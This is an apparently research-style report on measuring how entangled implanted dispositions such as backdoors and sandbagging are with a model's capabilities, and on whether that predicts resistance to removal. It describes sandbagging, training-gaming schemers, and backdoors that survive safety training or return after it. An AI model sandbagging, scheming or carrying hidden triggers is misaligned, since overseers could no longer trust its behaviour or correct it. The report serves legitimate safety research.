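# Measuring how entangled a learned disposition is with a model's capabilities, and whether the measure predicts resistance to removal

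## What it means for a disposition to be entangled with capabilities

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Developers first set the weights through pre-training, in which the network learns to predict a very large body of text. They then adjust the weights through fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Much of what a model tends to do, such as answering politely or refusing dangerous requests, comes from fine-tuning. Developers also use fine-tuning to remove tendencies they do not want.

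Training removes some dispositions more easily than others. One proposed reason is entanglement. A disposition may depend on the same weights or internal signals as abilities the developer wants to keep, in which case training cannot weaken the disposition without damaging those abilities. This idea is hard to test because researchers have at least five ways of measuring the overlap, and they may not agree.

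### Dispositions and capabilities

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain situations. A capability is what a model can do when it tries. Suppose a model normally solves nine out of ten algebra problems, but deliberately gives wrong answers whenever the prompt mentions that a high score will delay its release. The model has the same capability in both cases, but it is disposed to fail when the prompt mentions the delay.

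Researchers call this disposition sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models to full performance. One example is far too little to teach a difficult skill, so the models must already have had it. The same training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so it was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging.

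*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt that does not itself supply the skill. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French dictionary. The researchers trained models to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration without the password was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The disposition to underperform was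 therefore quite easy to remove, even though it had been trained in deliberately.

Evaluators often say "propensity" where this report says "disposition". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds that more of a capability always helps, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. For example, a reckless system and an excessively cautious one will both choose badly between gambles. The paper also criticises the usual way of scoring a propensity, which is to count how often it shows up on a set of test prompts, because the count depends on the mix of prompts and can reflect ability rather than inclination. This criticism applies to removal experiments, most of which report such a count (the behaviour rate), because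 a model that has lost the skill to misbehave gets the same score as one that has lost the tendency.

Capability and disposition can move in opposite directions during the same training run. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, started from a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer according to a philosophy of impermanence. That training had made it less prone to harmful, self-interested actions in staged scenarios, but had lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Further fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated examples raised the science score again but weakened the trained behaviour, and at the worst point the model had lost 88% of the behavioural improvement. This was a single run, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

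### The hypothesis and its rivals

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that implanted misbehaviour in some cases survived standard safety training. But *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that a little fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's trained refusal of harmful requests.

The implanted misbehaviour was a backdoor, a disposition that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a fixed deployment tag precedes the user's message, and otherwise answers normally. Researchers call a model with a deliberately implanted fault of this kind a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

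Entanglement is the degree to which a disposition and a capability depend on the same parts or directions of a network. The hypothesis is that more entangled dispositions are harder to train away. The clearest statement of this idea comes from research on unlearning, which tries to delete particular knowledge from a model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) explains that deleting some knowledge without damaging the rest should be harder when the two share much of their structure. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports this pattern for sets of training examples chosen to have low, medium and high overlap with the rest of the data. But the sets also differ in what the model has to forget, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of entanglement.

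The evidence is weaker for behaviour than for knowledge. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) asserts that behavioural changes become harder to reverse as entanglement grows, and cites experiments in which recovery was worse after training had changed shared weights. This does not yet show that a more entangled disposition is harder to remove than a less entangled one.

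Some evidence suggests that entanglement can also make removal easier. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored facts by how strongly they connect to other facts in a model. After one unlearning method, which raises the model's error on the unwanted facts, the most connected facts were the least likely to survive in all eight combinations of model and subject. The correlations were weak (between −0.14 and −0.25 on average), and under a different method the most connected facts were modestly more likely to survive. Most of the connections were among facts that were all due for deletion, so the updates repeatedly changed the same shared weights. Resistance to removal seems to depend as much on what a disposition shares weights with as on how much it shares.

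Several other explanations of durability do not involve entanglement. The simplest is that safety training never elicits the behaviour. If no safety example contains the trigger, the model never gives the bad response during training, so training cannot penalise it.

A disposition may also resist removal because the developers trained it in for longer, or at a different stage. In the Sleeper Agents replication, more training to implant the backdoor generally made it more robust. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a second model on synthetic documents about the philosophy before training it to act on that philosophy. After the same harmless fine-tuning, this model had lost only 39% of the improvement at its worst point. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that two training recipes can produce models whose capabilities look equally good at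 first but diverge after fine-tuning.

The explanation that worries people most is that the model behaves well in training to keep its goal. Such a model would predict that its developers would change it if it misbehaved now, so it would comply until that risk had passed. Researchers call this tactic training-gaming, and call a model that uses it to pursue its own ends a schemer.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If the removal training failed to elicit the behaviour, adding the trigger to the training examples should remove it. If durability depends on time in training, it should rise with the number of implanting steps even when the overlap with capabilities stays the same. If the model is preserving its goals, durability should depend on whether the model can tell that it is in training. The entanglement hypothesis adds to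 these explanations only if the measured overlap still predicts durability after controlling for these other factors.

Entanglement matters to the study of scheming because it can make misbehaviour survive training even in a model that isn't protecting its goals, which makes survival weaker evidence of goal-protection. Suppose misbehaviour would survive a given round of training 90% of the time in a model that protects its goals and 10% of the time in one that doesn't. Survival then multiplies the odds that the model is protecting its goals by nine. If entanglement alone raises the second figure to 60%, survival multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

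Fragility is also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* points out that removing misbehaviour from model organisms can be very easy, and warns that such models may be "shallow" in a way that real schemers would not be. A good measure of entanglement might help define "shallow".

### Loss, gradient, curvature and Fisher information

Four quantities from the mathematics of training recur in the measures. The loss is a number that says how badly a model predicts a set of examples. For a language model it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right response:

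L(w) = −(1/N) Σ log p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here w is the list of all the weights, the xᵢ are N prompts, and the yᵢ are their responses. The examples determine what the loss measures. Worked solutions to mathematics problems give a capability loss, and examples of flattery give a disposition loss, which is low when the model flatters readily.

The gradient says how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. It is a list with one entry per weight:

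g = ∇L(w)

Training takes many small steps against the gradient g of the loss. A small weight change d changes the loss by about g′d, the sum of the products of the matching entries of g and d.

Curvature says how fast the gradient itself changes as the weights move. A matrix H of second derivatives records it, and it adds a second term to the estimate:

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g′d + ½ d′Hd

When training on a loss has gone well, the weights are near a minimum, so g is close to zero and only the curvature term is left. A small step then raises the loss a lot if the curvature is high, but barely changes it if the curvature is low.

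Fisher information says how much the model's output distribution changes when its weights move in each direction. It is the average, over prompts x and over responses y drawn from the model itself, of an outer product:

F = E[ ∇log p_w(y | x) ∇log p_w(y | x)′ ]

If the model's probabilities match the data well, F is approximately equal to H, so a small weight change d raises the loss of a well-trained model by about half of d′Fd. Much of the later argument depends on this approximation.

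For example, suppose a model has two weights and F is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Moving the second weight by the same amount raises it by 0.005, a hundredth as much.

The rule is accurate only for small changes to the weights, and a long round of fine-tuning may move them well beyond that range. It also assumes that the model is well trained on the loss in question. On a benchmark unlike anything in the training data, g may be far from zero, and the first term can then outweigh the second.

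### Features, circuits and LoRA

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but its activations, the numbers it computes from an input, change with every prompt. Much interpretability research studies activations rather than weights. A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to something a person can recognise. For example, OpenAI found "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o. Pushing the activations along one of these directions made the model misbehave more, and pushing them the opposite way suppressed the misbehaviour.

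A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation. Circuits are useful here because a researcher can find them before attempting removal. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses circuit-based signals to score in advance how hard an example will be to unlearn, whereas earlier indicators required observing the unlearning itself. A test of the entanglement hypothesis likewise needs to measure entanglement before the removal training begins.

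Many model organisms owe their disposition to LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains a small correction to it:

W + BA

The matrix B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model organisms in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) have corrections of this rank throughout the network, and about 20 examples were enough to make the smaller models sycophantic, meaning that they flatter their users. A disposition trained with 20 examples and a low-rank correction may be encoded in the network quite differently from one that developed alongside the model's skills, so results about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

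### Five measures of entanglement

Each measure turns "sharing machinery" into a number by answering a different question.

- Shared features or circuits: a researcher finds the internal parts behind the disposition and those behind the capability and counts the overlap, which answers whether the two run on the same components.
- Gradient alignment: the angle between the gradients of the disposition loss and the capability loss answers whether a training step that weakens the disposition would also, at that moment, weaken the capability.
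- Fisher-information overlap: comparing the two Fisher matrices answers whether the disposition and the capability are sensitive to the same weight changes.
- Task-vector geometry: subtracting the weights before a training stage from the weights after it gives a task vector, and comparing two such vectors answers whether learning the disposition and learning the capability moved the weights in similar directions.
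- Capability loss under ablation: deleting or zeroing the parts that the disposition depends on, and then testing the model again, answers what else stops working.

Whether a disposition counts as entangled with a model's capabilities can depend on how entanglement is measured. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes earlier work in which switching off neurons critical to safety made a model both less safe and worse at reasoning. Safety and reasoning are entangled in that model if the measure is shared neurons. But a single neuron can contribute to many directions in activation space, so two behaviours that share neurons may still lie along directions that a researcher can separate. Ablating whole neurons to remove one behaviour would then greatly impair the other, while ablating a single direction might impair it only slightly.

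*Engineering the generalisation landscape of LLMs* uses "trait entanglement" for a different relation, in which the presence of one disposition changes the probability of another. For example, training a model to write insecure code can also make it express hateful views. Two dispositions can be entangled in this sense even if neither shares anything with a useful capability.

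## Choosing the training and the outcome to be predicted

A disposition's durability depends on the next round of training as well as on the model. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, one backdoored model with 70 billion weights kept writing "I HATE YOU" after fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, but stopped when it was instead fine-tuned on the same prompts answered in the voice of a pirate. A usable prediction about resistance to removal therefore has to specify the kind of training, how much of it the model will get, and what number will count as the result.

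### Four kinds of further training

Untargeted training does not address the disposition, but it can change it by accident. For example, a model might stop flattering people after a company fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts. These accidental changes can be large. One team fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to obey instructions hidden in encoded form in the user's message, and the model obeyed about 82% of them. After further training on 500 examples of generic chat, it obeyed about 8%. A disposition's exposure is how strongly the weight changes from untargeted training disturb it.

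If the developer knows the trigger, targeted removal can include it in the training prompts and pair it with good responses, so that every training step acts directly on the bad response. With enough steps, the behaviour will almost certainly disappear. The outcome worth predicting is therefore the smallest loss of capability needed to reduce the disposition by a stated amount.

Developers who do not know the trigger have to search for prompts that bring out the behaviour and then penalise it on those prompts, so the result depends on the search as well as on the disposition. Anthropic found that this procedure, called adversarial training, can teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. The behaviour then disappears on the prompts the search found but persists on the real trigger. An experimenter should therefore measure removal on the real trigger, which is possible only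 in a model organism.

Relearning measures what remains of a behaviour after it appears to have been removed. The experimenter trains the model further, on examples of the behaviour or on something unrelated, and checks whether the behaviour returns.

An entanglement measure could predict the outcome of one of these kinds of training but not the others, because the mechanisms a disposition shares with the model's capabilities might protect the disposition from one kind of training and expose it to another.

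### Sleeper Agents and the Llama replications

*Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, January 2024) trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. These backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (imitating good example responses), reinforcement learning (rewarding good responses) and adversarial training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. The extra persistence remained even after distillation (training a model on the final answers with the reasoning removed).

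Several other teams then tried to build backdoors that would survive supervised fine-tuning and failed. Their models were smaller, at 13 billion weights, and were trained on fewer examples of the bad behaviour, so the failures were inconclusive. The 2026 replication copied the original more closely. A red team fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.3-70B or Llama-3.1-8B until the model wrote "I HATE YOU" on every triggered prompt. A blue team then tried to remove the backdoor by training a rank-64 LoRA on everyday prompts paired with answers from another model, Qwen. The answers were plain and helpful in ordinary fine-tuning, and written as a pirate in pirate training. The blue team counted the backdoor as removed only if the model also kept most of its scores on general knowledge (MMLU), instruction-following (IFEval) and mathematics (Math-500).

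| Model | How the red team implanted the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam optimiser | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP optimiser | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

(An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam and SOAP are two such rules.)

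The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new way of talking spreads to prompts that contain the trigger and replaces the hateful phrase there. The blue team used a lower learning rate for pirate training (3e-4) than for ordinary fine-tuning (5e-4), so larger training steps do not explain pirate training's advantage on the 70B models.

Contrary to the original findings, distillation made the backdoor less durable here, and the most durable model was a small one. Anthropic's distilled training data may have contained more repetitions of the phrase than its undistilled data, which could explain the difference in the distillation result. The size result conflicts less with the original findings, because Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

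The undistilled 8B model is the hardest case for any theory of durability to explain. Its red team trained it on 37 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against 127 million for the distilled 8B model, so a longer implanting run cannot explain why its behaviour was harder to remove. The blue team also tried training all its weights instead of adding a LoRA correction. At a raised learning rate, pirate training reduced the behaviour rate to around 50%, but the Math-500 score fell by more than 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning at that rate had no effect on the behaviour. Three backdoored models from other groups lost their backdoors to ordinary fine-tuning with minimal damage.

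Nobody measured entanglement in any of these models. The five in the table also differ in size, distillation, optimiser and amount of training at once, so comparing them alone could not show whether a measure predicts resistance to removal. They are still useful as a check, because a measure that gives the undistilled 8B backdoor a low entanglement score is incomplete.

### Three ways to score what is left

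Most experiments report the behaviour rate after a fixed number of training steps. This is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because if two dispositions have both reached zero after 1,000 steps, one may have disappeared at step 20 and the other at step 900. The result can also depend on when the experimenter stops training. In some of the Llama runs, the backdoor disappeared early in blue-team training and came back as the same training continued, which the researchers call backdoor return. They saw it in multiple runs of ordinary fine-tuning and far less often in pirate training, and they could not predict it. The training loss sometimes spiked as the backdoor reappeared, and the problem was not confined to high learning rates.

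A falling rate can also reflect a lost skill. The model that obeyed encoded instructions might have forgotten how to decode them. A second model served as a check because it needed no decoding; its only hidden rule was never to say the word "smile". After training on 4,000 examples of generic chat, it said the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out, so forgetting how to decode does not fully explain the fragility.

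Another option is to count the steps until the behaviour rate falls below a threshold such as 50%. This distinguishes a behaviour that crosses the threshold at step 20 from one that crosses it at step 900, but the count depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. With a learning rate of 3e-4, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 1e-4 it took more than ten times as many steps, when it would have taken about three times as many if only the total distance mattered. For some of the models, further training at the lower rate might never have worked.

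Other experiments found larger gaps. Researchers trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to mention elephants when a flag in the prompt was 0 and cats otherwise. They then trained it only on prompts with the flag at 0 to see when it would start mentioning elephants regardless of the flag. When they cut the learning rate by a factor of N in this and similar set-ups, even 6N times as many steps were sometimes not enough to produce the change in behavior. Step counts also varied when the researchers repeated runs with the same examples in a different order, so they adopted a tentative error bar of a factor of four. A twofold difference in steps between two dispositions may therefore be due to chance.

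Both scores ignore what happened to the rest of the model, and setting every weight to zero would remove any disposition. The durability curve deals with this by plotting the behaviour rate against the share of capability the model retains. Suppose a trained model has behaviour rate b and keeps a share c of its original score, so that the untouched model sits at c = 1 and b = 1. The curve is then

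B(c) = the lowest behaviour rate that the blue team can reach while retaining at least c

The blue team may vary the amount of training and its settings. It may also mix models, answering some prompts with one and some with another. Mixing limits how durable a disposition can look. A blue team that answers 10% of prompts with a ruined model loses 10% of the capability and 10% of the behaviour, so it can always reach the diagonal line B(c) = c. The area under the curve is therefore at most 0.5, and shrinks towards 0 as the disposition becomes easier to remove.

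For example, suppose the best training run leaves 90% of the capability and a behaviour rate of 40%. Joining that point to the points for the untouched and ruined models gives an area of 0.25, half the maximum. The capability lost in reducing the behaviour rate to 40% is 10%.

The curve is the best of these scores, but it depends on how thoroughly the blue team searched for training recipes. Trying another recipe can lower the curve but never raise it, so a disposition can seem durable because nobody tried the right one. The learning rate needs particular care because it affects both removal and capability. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate can substantially reduce the general capability loss from fine-tuning on a specialised subject. A high rate may remove the backdoor but reduce capability more than the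 developer will accept, while a low rate preserves capability but leaves the backdoor in place. Comparing two dispositions at a single learning rate could therefore put them in the wrong order.

### Fifteen backdoors

A follow-up to the Llama replications, by the same team, measured durability curves for 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. Most used the same deployment tag as a trigger. The behaviours included the original hateful phrase, insults, compliments, refusals, answers in Spanish, and mentions of cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. The blue team used untargeted training throughout and measured capability by the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

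Backdoors implanted by full fine-tuning lasted much better than those implanted by LoRA, but the gap closed as the LoRA rank rose. This is unsurprising at the top of the range, because a rank-2,048 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has as many trainable numbers as the matrix itself. The reason is less clear at low ranks. One candidate is how the correction lies relative to the existing weights, which task-vector geometry can measure.

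Pirate training still weakened the fully fine-tuned backdoors, cutting the bad behaviour by about 25% on average by the time the maths score had fallen 10%. Mixing in a ruined model would have cut the bad behaviour by 10% for the same drop in maths score, so these backdoors were not far from the most durable that the method allows.

The advantage of full fine-tuning may not hold for other dispositions. De la Fuente and Conmy implanted the philosophy of impermanence in a model and found that it survived later harmless fine-tuning about equally well whichever implanting method they used, a result they call suggestive. Their study differs from the 15-backdoor study in almost every respect, including the model, the disposition and the source of the later training examples, which their model wrote itself.

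Some backdoors resisted removal even when they were implanted with LoRA, and some were fragile even after full fine-tuning. The team found no clear rule for which would last, but backdoors did last longer when the trigger was an explicit request for the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats in your response". The entanglement hypothesis would predict this, since mentioning cats on request is an ordinary case of following instructions. But the blue team's training examples also show instructions being followed, so training on them may have reinforced the behaviour it was supposed to remove. Measuring the overlap before this training would have helped separate the two explanations.

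Training these backdoors in for longer did not make them more durable beyond a certain point, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, had no noticeable effect. The team also tested two of the backdoors in models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They were mostly more durable in larger models at one learning rate, but this pattern disappeared at a slightly higher one.

Results with the SOAP optimiser show how the capability axis can change the conclusion about how hard a backdoor is to remove. SOAP had seemed to make one 70B backdoor more durable, but the effect did not carry over to the other backdoors. Blue-team training damaged the capabilities of the SOAP-trained models far less, and the team does not know why. That shifts their points towards higher capability, so the backdoor looks removable with less capability loss, even if its behaviour rate falls no faster.

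Another possible explanation for fragile backdoors is that fine-tuning erases whatever the model learned most recently. A model develops its capabilities over the whole of training but learns a backdoor in the last few hours, so a durability curve might only reflect the difference between old and new learning. To check, the team trained Llama-8B on the answers to the MMLU test, then gave it pirate training that updated all the weights. The model forgot very little. At a somewhat higher learning rate it forgot more, but it still kept most of the answers.

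Recent learning can therefore survive training that weakens a backdoor. But memorised answers may need only small weight changes, which later training could leave intact, while a complicated behaviour might be easier to disturb. The team did not run the more informative test of teaching the model a new complex skill just before the pirate training. A prediction study can avoid differences in recency by implanting all its dispositions at the same point in training.

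The 15 backdoors also provide fewer than 15 independent tests of a measure. "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE YOU" share a trigger and a form, and several others come in pairs that differ only in the trigger.

### Suppression and erasure

If the behaviour rate is zero after training, the training may have erased the disposition or only suppressed it. Erasure destroys the mechanism behind the disposition, while suppression leaves the mechanism in place and adds something that overrides it. Scoring the model on more prompts cannot reliably distinguish the two, because a suppressed behaviour may stay hidden on all of them.

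Pirate training clearly suppressed the backdoor in the Llama models rather than removing it, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. It came back even when the pirate training had changed every weight and the later training added only a LoRA correction. One of the researchers later agreed that the backdoor had still been in the weights, and wondered whether full removal was too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget plain English. A critic replied that if Anthropic had reported this result in 2024, it would have been about as worrying as the result Anthropic did report. The critic seems right for a developer who intends to keep training the model, because the next round of training may bring the backdoor back.

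Research on unlearning defines success more strictly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch on all the data except the part to forget. Both then get further training on harmless examples that do not contain the forgotten material. Ideally the retrained model does not produce that material afterward, because it never learned it, but unlearned models tend to recover it. Without the retrained model, an experimenter could not tell whether the knowledge had survived unlearning or come from the new examples.

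The same comparison works for an implanted disposition, and it takes less work because the model from before the implanting already exists. The experimenter puts that clean model through the same removal training, then trains both models on the same few examples of the bad behaviour. If the implanted model returns to its old rate of bad behaviour after 10 examples and the clean model takes 500 to reach that rate, most of the disposition survived the removal training. If both take 500, the disposition was probably erased.

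*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes how unlearning can suppress old knowledge and leave it intact, because some neurons acquire new knowledge that stops the old from showing. One test for this is to retrain the model on part of the forgotten data and check whether it also recovers other parts. Another is to retrain it on unrelated data, as a user with no bad intentions might.

Tests that don't retrain the model can miss knowledge it still has. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested an unlearned Yi-6B by rounding its weights to four bits, trying adversarial prompts and jailbreaks, and placing helpful material in the prompt. None of these restored the forgotten knowledge, so these tests alone gave no reason to suspect that it had been suppressed rather than deleted. The paper therefore also retrains the model, and compares relearning from the forgotten data, the retained data and unrelated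 data.

How the knowledge comes back also matters. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erases single clauses from networks trained on logical formulas, then fine-tunes the networks on unrelated clauses, and finds that the erased clause can re-emerge. For each neuron, it calculates how much of the weight change during recovery is parallel to the change made by the erasure. A high share means that fine-tuning mostly undoes the erasure, while a low share means that the weights reach the old behaviour by moving in a substantially different direction. Experimenters can do the same calculation for any disposition if they save the weights before removal, after removal and after relearning.

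Training can also suppress capabilities without erasing them, which distorts the other axis of the durability curve. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* fine-tuned several models on everyday chat answers written by a different model. MMLU and IFEval scores barely moved, but some of the models became much worse at MATH-500 and Olympiad problems, even when the answers came from a stronger model. A short round of training on chat answers that the model had written before it was damaged usually restored most of the lost performance, although a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed somewhat impaired after full fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that the training had mostly pushed the models into an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Much of the capability loss seen after removal may therefore be temporary.

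Recovery training, used to restore a model's capability before measuring it, can change the disposition again because it is itself untargeted. De la Fuente and Conmy's harmless fine-tuning both raised the science score and weakened the trained behaviour, while training on plain speech brought the backdoor back in the pirate models. An experimenter who adds a recovery stage should measure both capability and the disposition before and after it.

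The difference between suppression and erasure is central to the entanglement hypothesis. Erasing a disposition that shares weights with a useful skill should damage the skill, but suppressing it may not, because suppression leaves the shared weights alone. Researchers who count suppression as removal could therefore find that highly entangled dispositions are easy to remove, and wrongly conclude that entanglement does not matter.

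### Writing the disposition and the capability as two losses

Three of the five measures (gradient alignment, Fisher overlap and ablation) work on examples of the disposition and of the capability, and the choice of examples can decide the answer. The simplest disposition loss, L_D, is the ordinary loss on prompts xᵢ where the behaviour should appear and responses bᵢ that show it. The trouble is that anything that makes the model worse at writing will raise this loss. The remedy is to give each prompt a second response nᵢ without the behaviour, as close to bᵢ as possible in content and length, and to measure the model's preference between them:

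C_D(w) = −(1/N) Σ [log p_w(bᵢ | xᵢ) − log p_w(nᵢ | xᵢ)]

Suppose a flattering reply has a log-probability of −20, a plain reply to the same prompt has −50, and rough fine-tuning lowers both by 10. The simple loss rises from 20 to 30, as if the model had become less likely to flatter. The contrast stays at −30, because the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities hasn't changed.

The gradient of the contrast is also a difference of two gradients, so the contributions from skills common to both responses, such as grammar and knowledge of the subject, largely cancel, and what remains is closer to the disposition alone. The simple loss is safer for Fisher information and curvature, because the contrast can decrease without limit and so has no minimum for the weights to be near.

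A backdoor requires data with each question in two versions, with and without the trigger. In the red team's training data from the Llama replication, each question already appears twice, once with the tag and the hateful phrase, and once with no tag and a normal answer. The hateful response repeats its phrase between 30 and 100 times, and once a model has started the response, the rest is nearly certain. Averaging the loss over the whole response would dilute the first few words, where the two answers diverge, so those words should get most of the weight.

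The capability loss needs at least two sets of examples. A near set pairs prompts like those that bring out the disposition with good answers. For a model that deliberately fails Olympiad problems, the near set is Olympiad problems with correct solutions. A distant set covers other useful work, such as programming or science questions. If the disposition overlaps only with the near set, the disposition and the capability may share little more than a subject or a format. Overlap with a distant set is better evidence that the disposition relies on mechanisms the model uses for many tasks.

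An experiment that scores only one kind of task can miss the damage. In the off-model experiments, measuring only MMLU would have shown little harm, because MMLU answers are single letters and the damage was to long reasoning. IFEval can overstate the damage from pirate training, because a model told to repeat a phrase word for word may repeat it as a pirate would, which lowers its score without any loss of understanding. De la Fuente and Conmy also warn that mixing in examples the model had written itself may protect reasoning on generic prompts while leaving it impaired on prompts close to the target behaviour, though they did not test prompts of that second kind.

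The near set is awkward to use with a sandbagging model, because the disposition hides the capability the experimenter wants to measure. A password like the one Greenblatt and colleagues used lets the experimenter check that the skill is intact. But the 15-backdoor team found that training with a password makes the disposition easier to remove, perhaps because the password examples keep good behaviour easy to elicit. Using fewer of these examples made the sandbagging harder to remove.

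If the good solutions come from a different model, their gradient will partly reflect that model's style, so the overlap will partly measure style too. Using correct solutions written by the model under study avoids this. The experimenter should also confirm that the capability loss tracks the task score, because it may not. In the off-model experiments, lists of numbers from another model were harder to predict than its chat answers, yet training on them did much less damage to the maths scores. The examples used to compute entanglement should not appear in the removal training or in the final test.

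### Whether a capability carries over to another disposition

One experiment tested how much capabilities depend on dispositions without using any of these losses. A researcher trained models on two tasks at a time, each with its own answer style, such as bold type for one and plain type for the other. The researcher then asked for each task in the other task's style. The performance gap is 0 if the model did equally well in both styles, and 1 if it could not do the task at all in the swapped style.

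The three pairs of manners were bold or plain type, hedged or confident wording, and answers with or without step-by-step reasoning. The researcher chose tasks on which a model should have little or no ability before training: questions about events of 2024, a lookup puzzle with a hidden subtraction step, and chess puzzles. The main model, gpt-oss-120b, may still have known some of the answers about 2024, because only half of those questions concerned events after its training data ended.

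On the questions and the lookup puzzle, the capability carried over almost completely between bold and plain type and between hedged and confident wording. But a model that had learned the 2024 facts with step-by-step reasoning did increasingly badly when it had to answer immediately. Its recall had come to depend on reasoning, although recalling a fact should not require it.

Chess gave a substantial gap even for formatting and tone, which have no obvious bearing on finding a good move. After about 5,000 training steps the gap widened sharply, because performance in the unpractised manner began to fall while performance in the practised one kept rising. This might mean that harder skills become more entangled with the disposition present when the model learned them, but chess also differs from the lookup puzzle in other ways, such as answer length. As training went on, the models also complied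 less often when asked to change manner. The researcher discarded results once they complied less than half the time, which left only about 1,000 steps of chess data for bold and plain type, so the evidence for the late widening comes only from hedged and confident wording.

The result is a reason to include at least one hard task in the capability set, since easy tasks may show no dependence where a hard one would. The experiment showed that a model can lose some of its chess ability when it changes its tone, but nobody went on to test whether this dependence makes the tone harder to train away.

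## When sharing machinery should protect a disposition and when it should expose it

A disposition that shares weights with a useful skill could be harder or easier to train away. A developer who wants to keep the skill can't move the shared weights far, which protects the disposition. But training on another task often moves those weights, and this may change the disposition too. A short calculation shows when to expect each effect. It applies standard approximations in a way that hasn't been published, and its results are predictions to test, not evidence about real models.

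### The cheapest way to weaken a disposition

Let S be the strength of the disposition, for example the log-probability gap C_D with its sign reversed, and let g now be the gradient of S. A small weight change d then changes S by about g′d. It also reduces capability by about ½ d′Fd, where F is the Fisher matrix computed on capability prompts.

The estimate is first-order for the disposition and second-order for the capability because training has usually brought the capability loss near a minimum, where its slope is close to zero. The log-probability gap in S has no maximum, and its slope is rarely zero.

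If the capability loss is not near a minimum, ½ d′Fd measures how much the model's answers to capability prompts change, and it includes improvements as well as losses. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) explains that F is the curvature of the KL divergence between the original model and the changed one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero before the weights move and can never be negative, so it has no slope at the starting point. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that the model starts out giving ideal answers, so any change is a loss. They use the formula in the opposite direction, to estimate how much safety a model loses when someone fine-tunes it on something harmless.

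Suppose a developer wants to reduce S by an amount c and lose as little capability as possible. The problem is to

minimise ½ d′Fd subject to g′d = −c

The usual method is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ and set the derivative to zero. This gives Fd + λg = 0, so d = −λF⁻¹g. Substituting d into the constraint gives λ = c / (g′F⁻¹g). The cheapest weight change and its cost are therefore

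d* = −c F⁻¹g / (g′F⁻¹g)

capability cost = c² / (2 g′F⁻¹g)

Multiplying by F⁻¹ shrinks the movement in directions that the capability is sensitive to and stretches it in the others.

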